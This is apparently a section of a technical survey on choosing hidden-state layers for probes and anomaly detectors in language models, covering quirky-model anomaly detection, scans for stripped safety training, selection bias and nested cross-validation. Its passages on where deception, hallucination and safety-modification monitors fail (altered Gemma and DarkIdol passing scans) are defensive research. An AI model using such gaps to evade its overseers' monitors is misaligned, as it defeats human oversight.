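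Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors fitted without labelled anomalies on quirky versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Because a detector could do well on the original data just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice, they used 16 names with the same effect as Alice and 16 with the same effect as Bob. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set had harder questions and different names of both kinds, and the detectors had to flag the Bob-like cases. With the extra names, detection on Mistral got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition.

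The table gives results for addition and for judging sentiment. "Mean" is the average AUROC of the individual layers, and "combined" is the AUROC after combining the scores from all layers. The local outlier factor compares the density of points around a state with the density around its neighbours. The "quantum entropy" detector also uses the unlabelled test data to find directions with excess variance, so it has an advantage over detectors fitted to normal text alone.

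| Detector and model | Addition, mean | Addition, combined | Sentiment, mean | Sentiment, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, Llama | 0.925 | 1.000 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
| Mahalanobis, Mistral | 0.891 | – | 0.597 | – |
| Local outlier factor, Mistral | 0.855 | 0.999 | 0.619 | 0.658 |
| Quantum entropy, Llama | 0.935 | 1.000 | 0.635 | 0.789 |
| Quantum entropy, Mistral | 0.919 | 1.000 | 0.746 | 0.975 |

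On addition, detection is already good at the average layer and nearly perfect when layers are combined. On sentiment, Llama's Mahalanobis detector is close to chance both at the average layer and with layers combined, even though Llama had learned the sentiment quirk well and so behaved differently for the two kinds of name. Combining layers helps a great deal only with the quantum entropy detector, most clearly in Mistral.

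The paper's tables also have a column for the best layer, but it can't show the true maximum for each task. For Llama's Mahalanobis detector, it lists layer 10 on every task, and that layer's score on sentiment is 0.503, below the mean of 0.532. The scores appear to come from one fixed layer. If so, they show that the same detector at the same layer can be perfect on one task, with 1.000 on addition, and useless on another, such as sentiment.

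Johnston and colleagues found that much of this variation followed the distance between the two classes. For each task, model and layer, they computed

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\text{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all directions. No Mahalanobis detector did well at a layer where $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1.

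The theory section's 4,096-dimension example predicts a change in about this range. If the variance were equal in every direction, $S$ would be roughly the squared whitened shift divided by 4,096. The formula for the Mahalanobis detector then gives an AUROC of 0.62 at $S$ = 0.01 and 0.999 at $S$ = 0.1. Real variance is far from equal, so the close match may be partly luck, but it still supports the example's conclusion about how strongly an anomaly detector can depend on the layer. Computing $S$ requires labelled anomalies, so a user who has none can't use it to choose a layer.

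Changing the scoring rule did not help much. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis and local outlier factor detectors had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was lower, at 0.60, for detectors based on attribution, which estimates how much each attention head affects the answer. These detectors were worse overall but sometimes did slightly better than chance where detectors based on hidden states failed.

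It is also unclear how far the successful detectors responded to faulty reasoning. Bob's rule sometimes gives the correct answer. Averaged over tasks, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.828 in Mistral when Alice and Bob agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed, compared with 0.750 and 0.712 in Llama. A detector of unusual reasoning should flag Bob's cases even when his answer is correct, but a detector that responds to the type of name would produce the same result, because fine-tuning taught the models to distinguish the two groups of names. A better test would change the model's reasoning without any such cue in the prompt.

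Distribution shift also makes the results harder to interpret. In the population task, the correct answer was "true" for every trusted example and "false" for every Alice-like test example, so even the normal test cases differed from the trusted examples. Mistral's Mahalanobis detector still averaged 0.867 on this task, while Llama's averaged 0.504.

### Scanning for altered safety training

The same idea can apply to a whole model instead of a single input. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and other people publish altered versions that comply. Scanning the hidden states might reveal the alteration without testing the model's answers.

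*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) measures how far apart a model's activations are for harmful and harmless prompts. The scan uses 16 pairs of prompts per concept, such as "How do I build an explosive device at home?" and the same question about a birdhouse. It projects the last token's activations onto the difference between the two groups' means, then divides the gap between the groups by their pooled standard deviation. It repeats this at layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth and keeps the largest value. A value below 2 suggests missing safety training, and a value above 3.5 is a pass. The method involves the same problem of choosing layers as anomaly detection, though it isn't strictly an anomaly detector because the prompts are labelled.

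Two altered models passed the scan despite complying with nearly all of 20 harmful requests. One was a version of Gemma-2-9B whose maker had tried to remove the direction associated with refusal. The other was DarkIdol, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Messenger therefore checked every layer from 20% to 90% of the depth:

| Model | Altered? | Separation across the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, original | No | Lowest value 3.21 |
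| Gemma-2-9B, refusal direction altered | Yes | Lowest value 3.12 |
| DarkIdol | Yes | 4.01 to 5.45 |
| Dolphin-2.9 | Yes | At most 1.4 |

Dolphin, which the scan had already flagged, stood out at every layer, and DarkIdol stood out at none. The altered Gemma and the original both scored below 3.5 at two of the 30 layers tested, and both had their lowest score at the same layer. No threshold on these scores would reliably separate the two.

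Comparing the direction itself with that of the original model was more informative. A model passes this check if the cosine similarity is above 0.8 and the separation has changed by less than 20%. Messenger counts the altered Gemma as failing, but the result depends on the layer. At layer 33, where the original's separation was greatest, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by 15%, so the altered model would pass. It fails only at layers where the similarity is lower, dropping to 0.70 in the middle of the model.

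The direction check missed DarkIdol too. Messenger suggests, as one possibility, that DarkIdol's fine-tuning changed mainly the last layers or the output step. The sweep couldn't test this because it stopped at 90% of the depth. It also measured only the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, and a model can keep that distinction while no longer using it to refuse.

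## How picking the best layer inflates a reported score

A layer sweep gives one score per layer, and each score depends partly on which examples happened to be in the test set. The highest score probably benefited from this chance, so it overstates how well the detector will do at that layer on new data. Statisticians call this selection bias. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), which compared many ways of predicting people's life outcomes, uses another common name, the "winner's curse".

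### The best of 32 useless layers

Suppose a test set has 100 positives and 100 negatives, and the hidden states contain no information about the label. Every probe then has a true AUROC of 0.5, but the measured scores scatter around it. With $m$ positives and $n$ negatives, their standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}} = \sqrt{\frac{201}{120{,}000}} \approx 0.041$$

If none of 32 layers carries any signal and their scores are independent, the highest score will on average be 2.07 standard errors above chance. With a standard error of 0.041, that is an AUROC of 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.041 = 0.585. A layer chosen in advance would score that high by luck only about one time in fifty, so a researcher who reported only the best layer would seem to have found a weak signal.

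The size of the test set matters more than the number of layers. Testing 80 layers instead of 32 raises the expected maximum only to 0.60. With 32 layers, the expected maximum is 0.63 with 40 examples per class and 0.54 with 400. Sweeps often vary other settings too. Trying four token positions and five penalties at each of 32 layers makes 640 combinations, and if their scores were independent, the best would reach about 0.63 even with 100 examples per class.

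Scores from real layers are far from independent, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and every layer is scored on the same examples. Much of the random error therefore raises or lowers all the scores together. If the scores of every pair of layers had a correlation of $r$, the inflation would be multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the expected maximum from 0.585 to 0.527. This is only a rough guide, since real correlations are weaker between distant layers.

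The inflation also shrinks when one layer is much better than the rest, because that layer would score highest even without random variation. It is greatest when many layers are equally good. In that case, the reported score is too high, but the chosen layer is almost as good as the best one.

At a true AUROC of 0.9, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.023 for the same 200 examples. The difference between two layers has a standard error of 0.032 if their scores are independent and 0.010 if the correlation is 0.9. A gap of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence that one layer is better, unless the two layers rank the examples almost identically and a paired comparison on those examples confirms the difference.

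### Measured inflation

The clearest measurements come from outside language modelling. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed six models of EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. They chose a layer by its score on validation data and compared it with the layer that scored best on the test data. The penalty is

$$\pi = \max_l M_l^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{l}}^{\text{test}}$$

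where $M_l$ is the score at layer $l$ and $\hat{l}$ is the layer with the best validation score. Over 36 combinations of model, dataset and starting weights, the penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In nine of them, an intermediate layer beat the last one when the test data chose it, but the layer chosen on validation data did worse than the last.

$\pi$ also grows when validation picks a poor layer, so Jeon and colleagues may be oversimplifying when they call those nine results artefacts of choosing on the test data. In one case, with test recordings from just four people, the best test layer beat the last layer by only 0.006, while validation had picked an early layer that was 0.139 worse than the last. Most of that penalty probably reflects a bad choice of layer rather than a lucky test score.

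In language models, the measured inflation has been smaller. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models for properties of a word's spelling, such as its last letter. Peak accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than accuracy at layers chosen on separate data, depending on the task. They had 800 examples per task and probed only 12 layers in every model, so it is unsurprising that the inflation didn't grow with the model's depth.

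*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) argues that selection can't inflate its scores much because they change smoothly with depth. Its three best layers differed by less than 0.015 (in partial correlation, not AUROC). But a small gap between the top layers is weak evidence by itself. Among the 32 useless layers above, the top three scores would typically lie within 0.03 of each other, even though the best is inflated by 0.085.

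Selection bias doesn't cancel out when researchers compare detectors, because it can inflate one detector's score more than another's. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared three classifiers on 13 datasets. On one dataset, the error rates ranged from 16.67% to 16.81% when they tuned each classifier separately for every training set. They also tested a common shortcut, which tunes on the first five training sets and reuses the median settings for all of them. It lowered one classifier's error from 16.73% to 15.72%, a spurious gain about seven times the difference between the best and worst classifiers under separate tuning. The shortcut lowered error rates most when the tuning was least reliable. Similarly, a detector whose scores vary widely between layers can gain more from reporting only its best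 layer than a detector with steadier scores.

### Separate data for training, selection and testing

The simplest remedy is to split the labelled data into training, selection and test sets. The researcher fits a probe at every layer on the training set, picks the one that scores best on the selection set, and scores that probe once on the test set. The test score is an unbiased estimate of how the probe performs on data of the same kind, provided nobody changes the layer after seeing that score.

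Choosing the best layer reliably takes a lot of data. If the selection set has only 20 examples of each class, the AUROC estimate for a layer with a true AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.05, so the choice among good layers is close to random.

Cross-validation uses the data more efficiently. It divides the data into folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has been the test fold. But the best layer's cross-validated score is still inflated, because the same scores were used to choose that layer. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated random datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 features and no difference between the classes, then tuned two types of classifier by cross-validation. The lowest cross-validated error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets for one type and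 38% for the other, although both types did no better than chance on new data.

Nested cross-validation solves this by repeating the choice of layer inside each training set:

1. Divide the data into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining data into five inner folds. At each layer, train on four of them and score the fifth, rotate through all five, and average the scores.
3. Pick the layer with the highest average, along with the penalty and any other setting under comparison.
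4. Train a new probe at that layer on all the data outside the outer fold.
5. Score the probe once on the outer fold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each of the other outer folds set aside, and report the average of the five outer scores.
7. To get a detector for use, run steps 2 to 4 on the whole dataset.

For 32 layers, nested cross-validation requires 800 inner probes and five outer ones, all fitted to the same stored hidden states. Standardisation also belongs inside the loops, with means and variances computed from the training part alone. The inner scores shouldn't be reported as the result. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a simulation study from chemistry, calls them "untrustworthy" because selection has biased them.

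The selected layer may differ between outer folds. This is fine because the final average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including layer selection. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, predicted from the hidden state at the last token of a prompt whether Qwen3-4B would solve a programming task. Over 50 random splits, the inner loop selected layer 30 sixteen times, layer 29 thirteen times, and each of layers 31 to 36 at least twice. The cross-validated AUROCs of these eight layers were all between 0.873 and 0.878, and the nested estimate was 0.881, so the choice among them hardly mattered. But Di Cicco tested only the last eight of the model's 36 layers, and the two selected most often were the earliest of those, so an even earlier layer might have done better.

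The reported margin of ±0.008 applies only to the average over 50 splits of the same 444 tasks. For a fresh set of 444 tasks, the approximation used above gives roughly ±0.03. Repeating the splits is still useful because it shows how much the result depends on the division into folds. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues, 2014) recommends repeating nested cross-validation with new folds and reporting the lowest and highest results as well as the mean.

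Nested cross-validation doesn't always change the score much. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary cross-validation for probes of correct answers and found differences of 0.005 in Qwen2-7B and 0.026 in GPT-2-Large. The paper calls this bias negligible, but elsewhere it counts detectors within 0.02 of each other as matching, so a difference of 0.026 could change which detectors it counts as matching.

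### Keeping related examples together

A random split is a fair test only if the examples are unrelated. If a dataset contains several paraphrases of the same false answer, a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set, and a probe can score well by recognising the answer. Assigning whole groups of related examples to folds, in both the outer and inner loops, prevents this. Cho and colleagues group answers by question, and Acharya and colleagues group examples by the word in the prompt. Bajwa and Poesio keep the two members of each pair together.

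Splitting each question's true and false answers between the training and test sets can also lower a score. If the true answer is in the training set, a probe that learns to associate the question's topic with "true" will tend to misclassify the false answer in the test set.

Leakage between training and test data can distort the choice of layer as well as the score. Li and Subramani found that word identity gets harder to read from activations in deeper layers. A probe that benefits from repeated wording might therefore look best at a lower layer than it would with grouped splits, which keep examples with shared wording in the same set.

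### Intervals that include the choice of layer

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. If it resamples only the test scores of a finished probe, the interval leaves out the uncertainty about which layer to use. To include it:

1. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Choose a layer and train the probe on this sample, keeping copies of the same group in the same inner fold.
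3. Score the probe on the groups that the draw missed, usually about 37% of them.
4. Repeat several hundred times, and record the score and the chosen layer each time.

The spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on the data, and how often each layer is chosen shows how stable the choice is. The average score will be slightly too low, because each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct groups.

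Jeon and colleagues also recommend publishing the score at every layer. With an interval around each score, readers can see whether the chosen layer stands out or scores about the same as its neighbors. The intervals don't correct the best layer's score for selection, so a nested or held-out estimate is still needed alongside them.

### Choosing a layer for data that will differ

Even when done correctly, nested cross-validation only estimates performance on new examples of the same kind as those in the dataset. The best layer for those examples may not be the best for a different kind of deception or attack.

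Bajwa and Poesio chose their deception layer using training data alone. The layer's cross-validated AUROC was 1.000, but the best of five probes at that layer scored only 0.706 on role-played lies. Their probes for high-stakes situations lost 0.20 to 0.28 AUROC on real conversations. The main results cover only the chosen layers, so they don't show whether other layers would have done better. For deception, layers 11 to 20 were nearly tied in cross-validation.

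A developer can address this problem by choosing the layer on data that differs from the training data in the way that future data might. Suppose the developer has examples of four attack types, A to D, and wants to know how well the detector will detect a fifth. The developer reserves D for the final test, trains on A and B, and compares layers on C. Layer 10 might score 0.99 on new examples of A and B but 0.70 on C, while layer 20 scores 0.97 and 0.85. Layer 20 is then the better choice, although validation on new examples of A and B would have picked layer 10.

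One attack type is a very small sample, however many prompts it includes, so layer 20 may just happen to suit C. A safer method is to hold out A, B and C in turn, train on the other two each time, and choose the layer with the best average score on the held-out types. The developer can then train on all three at that layer and test on D. Repeating the whole procedure with each of the four types as the final test is nested cross-validation with attack types as folds.

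The layer should be chosen without using D. Otherwise, the score on D is the highest of many layers' scores, and D no longer stands in for an attack that the developer has never seen. For this reason, Dong and colleagues advise choosing the layer on a separate calibration set before deployment. Their own peak scores for prompt injection describe the strongest signal rather than expected performance.

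Choosing the layer more carefully can't fix every failure to transfer. In the earlier study of Gemma 3, choosing a new layer for each new kind of deception didn't help. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on a single dataset scored 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Training on several datasets together raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. When varied data are available, training on some of them may therefore help more than using all of them to compare layers.

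### Anomaly detectors without anomalies

Researchers can use held-out normal text to set an anomaly detector's threshold, for instance so that the detector flags 5% of normal inputs. But they can't tell which layer detects best from normal text alone. A detector that scores inputs at random can also flag 5% of normal inputs, and it would catch only 5% of the anomalies.

Tuning the layer for detection therefore relies on substitute anomalies, such as text from another dataset, scrambled sentences or known attacks, and the choice of substitute can determine which layer is selected. In Chiang and Lee's experiments, a developer who used foreign text as the substitute would have chosen layer 2. That layer was nearly useless against adversarial texts, but the validation score would not have shown this.

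*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* describes an image-recognition method by Abdelzad and colleagues that picks the best layer on a validation set and keeps that layer for other datasets. This works only if the real anomalies resemble those in the validation set.

A developer can choose the layer using several different kinds of substitute anomaly, then test the detector on a kind not used for that choice. If the best layer changes with each substitute, no single layer is a safe choice. Finding the same best layer each time is somewhat reassuring, but the real anomaly may still differ from every substitute. Developers should therefore name the substitutes when they report a score, because the score doesn't estimate how often the detector will catch other kinds of anomaly.

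## Rules for choosing or combining layers, compared

A user can fix the layer in advance, choose it with labelled or unlabelled data, or combine several layers. Two studies of hallucination detection, by Wang and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, compare many of these options. Each group proposes its own method, and neither includes the other's method in its main results.

### A fixed middle layer

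The cheapest rule is to use the layer halfway up the model, which requires no data at all. Lee and colleagues compared it with other fixed positions, using the same penalised logistic regression each time. The AUROCs are averages over Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all on paired examples, in which the models read prepared answers:

| Layer | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
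| A quarter of the way up | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.910 |
| Random | 0.879 | 0.943 | 0.931 | 0.918 |
| Last | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Middle | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Oracle | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

The middle layer scored only 0.011 below the oracle layer, while the last layer did no better than a random one. Choosing the middle layer worked well here partly because the best layers were near the middle (12 to 14 of 32 in Llama, 14 to 16 of 32 in Mistral and 18 of 28 in Qwen).

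Choosing the middle layer can reduce performance more when detection keeps improving with depth. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's sweep of Llama-3.3-70B on HaluBench, layers at relative depths of 0.40 and 0.60 scored 0.105 and 0.036 below the best single layer. A layer halfway up would probably have scored between the two.

### The best validation score

With labelled data, a user can fit a probe at every layer and keep the layer with the highest cross-validated score. This rule adapts the choice to the model and task, but it favours the layer where the probe best separates the classes in that data, even if the probe relies on a shortcut.

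Lee and colleagues give no separate result for choosing a single layer by cross-validation. They list it as equivalent to using the oracle layer, the one that scores best on the test data, at 0.952. The two results would be identical only if cross-validation always picked the oracle layer. The difference is probably small on these datasets, because neighbouring layers score almost the same and the smallest dataset has over 4,000 examples.

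### The earliest informative layer

The layer with the best validation score may be a poor choice if the probe has to work in a new setting. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule for this case. Its quirky models, described earlier, answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob.

The correct answer and the model's answer are nearly always the same on Alice's prompts, so a probe trained on them could learn to predict either. Probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's wrong answer on Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, even though such probes can look as good as middle-layer probes on Alice's prompts.

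Their rule therefore gives up a little validation score in exchange for an earlier layer. A layer $l$ counts as informative if

$$\text{AUROC}_l - 0.5 \ge 0.95\,(\text{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5)$$

where both scores come from validation data of the same kind as the training data, and $\text{AUROC}_{\max}$ is the highest score at any layer. The rule picks the earliest informative layer. If the best layer scores 0.90, for example, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88, and the first layer to reach 0.88 wins. If no layer qualifies, the rule falls back on the middle layer. That can happen only when every layer scores below 0.5, because otherwise the best layer always meets its own threshold.

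The rule can choose a much earlier layer than the oracle. In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep for "unknown" questions in Llama, the highest score in the earlier table is 0.921, at a relative depth of 0.875. The threshold is then 0.900, and the shallowest depth in the table that meets it is 0.375, with a score of 0.911.

Mallen and colleagues tested the rule by training probes on Alice's easy questions and applying them to Bob's hard ones. The best probe used the hidden states for both possible answers. At the earliest informative layer, its AUROC for the correct answer was 0.79, averaged over models and datasets. A last-layer probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53, and a last-layer probe trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between these two baselines.

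Probes at the chosen layer transfer well, but these scores don't measure how much of this is due to the rule. Mallen and colleagues also designed the rule after seeing how transfer varied with depth in the same models, so the scores may be slightly inflated.

The rule may also choose too early a layer. Its threshold can never exceed 0.975, so in the Gemma 3 deception sweep it would have chosen a layer in the first fifth of the model, where probes may only be recognising the system prompt. A user worried about both problems could apply the rule only to layers above some minimum depth, though that adds another setting to choose.

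### FEPoID, a rule without labels

Wang and colleagues choose the layer from the shape of the hidden states alone. Their rule, the First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID), relies on a pattern they saw in several models: intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers and often peaks again, higher, near the output. They suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects surface detail needed to predict the next token. The procedure is:

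1. Collect the hidden states of many texts at one token position, and estimate their intrinsic dimension at every layer with TwoNN.
2. Find the peaks, meaning layers whose dimension is higher than at the layers on either side.
3. Starting from the lowest layer, look at the next $w$ layers after each peak. Discard the peak if the dimension rises at every step across those layers and ends up higher than the peak itself.
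4. Choose the earliest peak that remains. If none remains, choose the earliest peak of all.

Here is an invented example with $w$ = 3:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 8 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 17 | 14 | 16 | 22 |

The first peak is at layer 2, where the value is 12. The next three values are 11, 13 and 15, which rise steadily and end above 12, so the rule discards this peak. The three values after the peak at layer 6 are 17, 14 and 16, which don't rise steadily, so FEPoID selects layer 6. Taking the highest dimension would give layer 10.

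FEPoID keeps an early peak if the dimension dips even once during the rise that follows. If layer 4 had a dimension of 10 instead of 13, that dip would interrupt the rise after layer 2, and FEPoID would choose layer 2. A longer window can therefore make the rule less likely to discard a peak. With $w$ = 7, the value used for most of the models, the rule discards a peak only if the dimension rises six times in a row. Wang and colleagues report that results were stable over a wide range of $w$, with one exception on TriviaQA.

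They compared FEPoID with six other rules. After each rule had chosen a layer, they used a small neural network trained on that layer to detect hallucinations in text the model had generated. The table gives mean AUROCs over five question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets, for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B:

| Rule | Questions, Llama | Questions, Mistral | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral |
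|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most consistent gradients | 0.6028 | 0.7436 | 0.5501 | 0.7098 |
| Largest relative gradient | 0.6879 | 0.7713 | 0.5767 | 0.7297 |
| Highest effective rank | 0.6860 | 0.7394 | 0.5924 | 0.7009 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.6843 | 0.8071 | 0.5997 | 0.7342 |
| Lowest curvature | 0.6970 | 0.8472 | 0.5708 | 0.7409 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.7250 | 0.8457 | 0.5910 | 0.7116 |
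| FEPoID | 0.7253 | 0.8531 | 0.6080 | 0.7711 |

(The two gradient rules come from research on which layers to fine-tune. They use the gradients of the probe's loss.)

On questions, FEPoID and validation loss are almost tied. The overall difference on Llama is 0.0003, although FEPoID did 0.021 better on SQuAD and 0.035 worse on TriviaQA. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, validation loss scored slightly higher (0.7105 to 0.7061). FEPoID has a clearer advantage on summaries, where it beat validation loss by 0.017 on Llama and 0.060 on Mistral.

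Validation loss may be a weak baseline, however. It depends on the probe's probabilities as well as its ranking of examples, so the layer with the lowest loss may not have the highest AUROC. Choosing the layer by validation AUROC would have been a fairer test. The main comparison also leaves out the fixed middle layer, so it doesn't show how much FEPoID improves on a rule that needs no computation.

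Curvature correlated strongly with task scores in Pythia-410M but was less reliable as a rule for picking a layer. Choosing the layer by curvature worked well for questions in Mistral, but on the same task in Llama it scored 0.028 lower than choosing by validation loss.

FEPoID chooses a layer without labels, but training the detector still requires them. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on thousands of labelled answers and used a labelled validation set to decide which version of the probe to keep. With those labels already available, choosing a layer by validation loss requires no extra ones. FEPoID took 10 seconds for all 32 layers of Llama and validation loss took 30, but saving 20 seconds matters little when a user chooses the layer only once.

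A label-free rule would be most valuable for anomaly detectors. But Wang and colleagues used FEPoID only with trained probes in their hallucination tests, and a good layer for a probe may not suit an anomaly detector.

### LayerMix, an average of five probes

LayerMix, proposed by Lee and colleagues, keeps several good layers instead of one:

1. Train a penalised logistic regression at every layer and score it by five-fold cross-validation on the training data.
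2. Keep the five layers with the highest scores.
3. Train a new probe at each of the five, using all the training data.
4. Average the five probabilities for each new input.

The five layers are usually neighbours. If they give a statement hallucination probabilities of 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, LayerMix gives it 0.7. Averaging helps to the extent that the probes make different mistakes. These AUROCs come from the same paired examples as the table of fixed layers:

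| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Average of probes at all layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Oracle layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |

Without using the test data to choose, LayerMix matched or beat the oracle layer in 72 of 75 combinations of model and dataset, with models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. When it won, the margin was often only 0.001 or 0.002. It ordered 4.6% of pairs wrongly, compared with 5.9% for the middle layer. Lee and colleagues estimate that this difference means 15 to 20% fewer false alarms for a detector that catches 90% of hallucinations.

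Most of that gain seems to come from choosing good layers rather than from averaging, since the oracle layer alone accounts for 0.011 of the 0.013 improvement over the middle layer. Averaging three, five, seven or ten layers gave mean scores between 0.952 and 0.954, so the number of layers hardly mattered. Averaging poorly chosen layers was less effective. The five layers with the largest standardised gap between the class means gave 0.943, probably because that measure ignores the other directions that a full probe uses.

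The small differences need some caution because when Lee and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a stricter form of nested cross-validation, the scores changed by up to 0.010, five times LayerMix's lead over the oracle layer. All of these results are also for paired examples. The direction learned from them failed in the earlier pilot on answers the model had written itself, and averaging five probes that have all learned the wrong direction wouldn't correct that.

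A second detector can also replace the average. Mallen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the outputs of all layers' probes on Alice's easy questions. When the probes were logistic regressions, the Mahalanobis distance from this Gaussian separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a mean AUROC of 0.94.

### Learned weights over layers

LayerMix gives its five layers equal weight, whereas an older method learns the weights along with the classifier. ELMo used this method in 2018, learning one weight per layer for each task, and the BERT pipeline study used the same kind of weighted sum to measure depth.

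A weighted sum of layers adds very few parameters, but it uses the same weights for every example and can't represent interactions between layers. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher, 2026) compared it with more flexible methods on text classification and sentence similarity.

Their own method averages the token states at each layer and treats the resulting vectors, one per layer, as the nodes of a graph. In each round, a small network updates every node using its neighbours' vectors. A classifier then reads a pooled version of all the nodes. One variant connects every pair of layers. The other, Cayley-Encoder, connects each layer to only four others, but in a pattern that lets information travel between any two layers in a few rounds. They also tested depth-wise attention (DWAtt), which uses the last layer's state to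 weight the layers for each input.

These are mean accuracies over their five classification tasks:

| Method | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 60.3 | 48.8 |
| Best layer | 64.9 | 63.6 |
| Learned weighted sum | 57.6 | 53.5 |
| Last layer, with a small neural network | 84.0 | 78.4 |
| Depth-wise attention | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| Fully connected graph | 87.4 | 87.3 |
| Cayley-Encoder | 88.2 | 89.7 |

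Ulanovski and colleagues emphasise that Cayley-Encoder beats the best layer by 25 points on average across four models. Most of this gain probably comes from adding a neural network rather than from combining layers. Adding a neural network to the last layer alone raised accuracy by 24 points in Llama and 30 in Qwen, and Cayley-Encoder beat that result by only 4 points in Llama and 11 in Qwen. Their table has no result for the same network on the best layer, and the last layer was unusually poor in Qwen, so some of the 11 points may come from avoiding that layer.

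In Llama, the weighted sum scored 2.7 points lower than the last layer alone, even though it could have matched that layer exactly by giving it all the weight. The training procedure is a more likely cause than the method itself, so this result is weak evidence against learned weights.

Combinations didn't always transfer better either. Ulanovski and colleagues trained their encoders on one set of sentence pairs and tested them on seven others. Cayley-Encoder had the top score in 17 of 28 cases. But on BIOSSES, a set of biomedical sentences, the best single layer beat every trained combination in all four models, by 72.8 to 55.3 for Cayley-Encoder in Llama. (The comparison favours the single layer if they chose it on BIOSSES itself.)

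The simplest combination is a plain average of the hidden states over all layers. *Choose Your Transformer* (Garbas, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) used this average to predict which of 20 models would do best on a task after fine-tuning. The best predictor had a correlation of 0.88 with the real results when it used the average and 0.65 when it used the last layer. Averaging makes models easier to compare when they hold useful information at different depths, but this doesn't show that an average is the best input for a detector on any one model.

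### Attention across layers

In 2025, Suresh and colleagues proposed cross-layer attention probing (CLAP) to detect hallucinations. As Lee and colleagues describe it, CLAP treats a text's hidden states at successive layers as a sequence. It projects each state to a common space, marks it with its layer number and passes the sequence through a two-block transformer, which can weight layers differently for different inputs.

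Lee and colleagues trained CLAP with its official code on their own stored hidden states. It averaged 0.928, below both LayerMix at 0.954 and the middle-layer probe at 0.941. The amount of training data may explain part of the gap:

| Dataset | Examples | Middle layer | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 4,135 | 0.924 | 0.896 |
| FaithDial | 5,848 | 0.946 | 0.935 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.954 | 0.953 |

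CLAP was furthest behind on the smallest dataset and almost level on the largest. It also trained on less of the data in each round, because Lee and colleagues used three-fold cross-validation for CLAP and five-fold for the other probes. Three datasets are too few to establish that the gap shrinks with more data, but a small transformer has far more parameters than a logistic regression and so probably needs more examples.

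The test also used CLAP outside its intended setting, since Suresh and colleagues designed it for text that a model is generating. Lee and colleagues say that their results don't cast doubt on CLAP's published scores. But the comparison does show that attention across layers isn't always better than one well-regularised linear probe.

Joining the states of several layers into one long vector had mixed results too. Lee and colleagues joined the layers at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth and got 0.870, lower than any of the three alone. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu's four-layer probe beat the best single-layer probe in Llama-3.3-70B.

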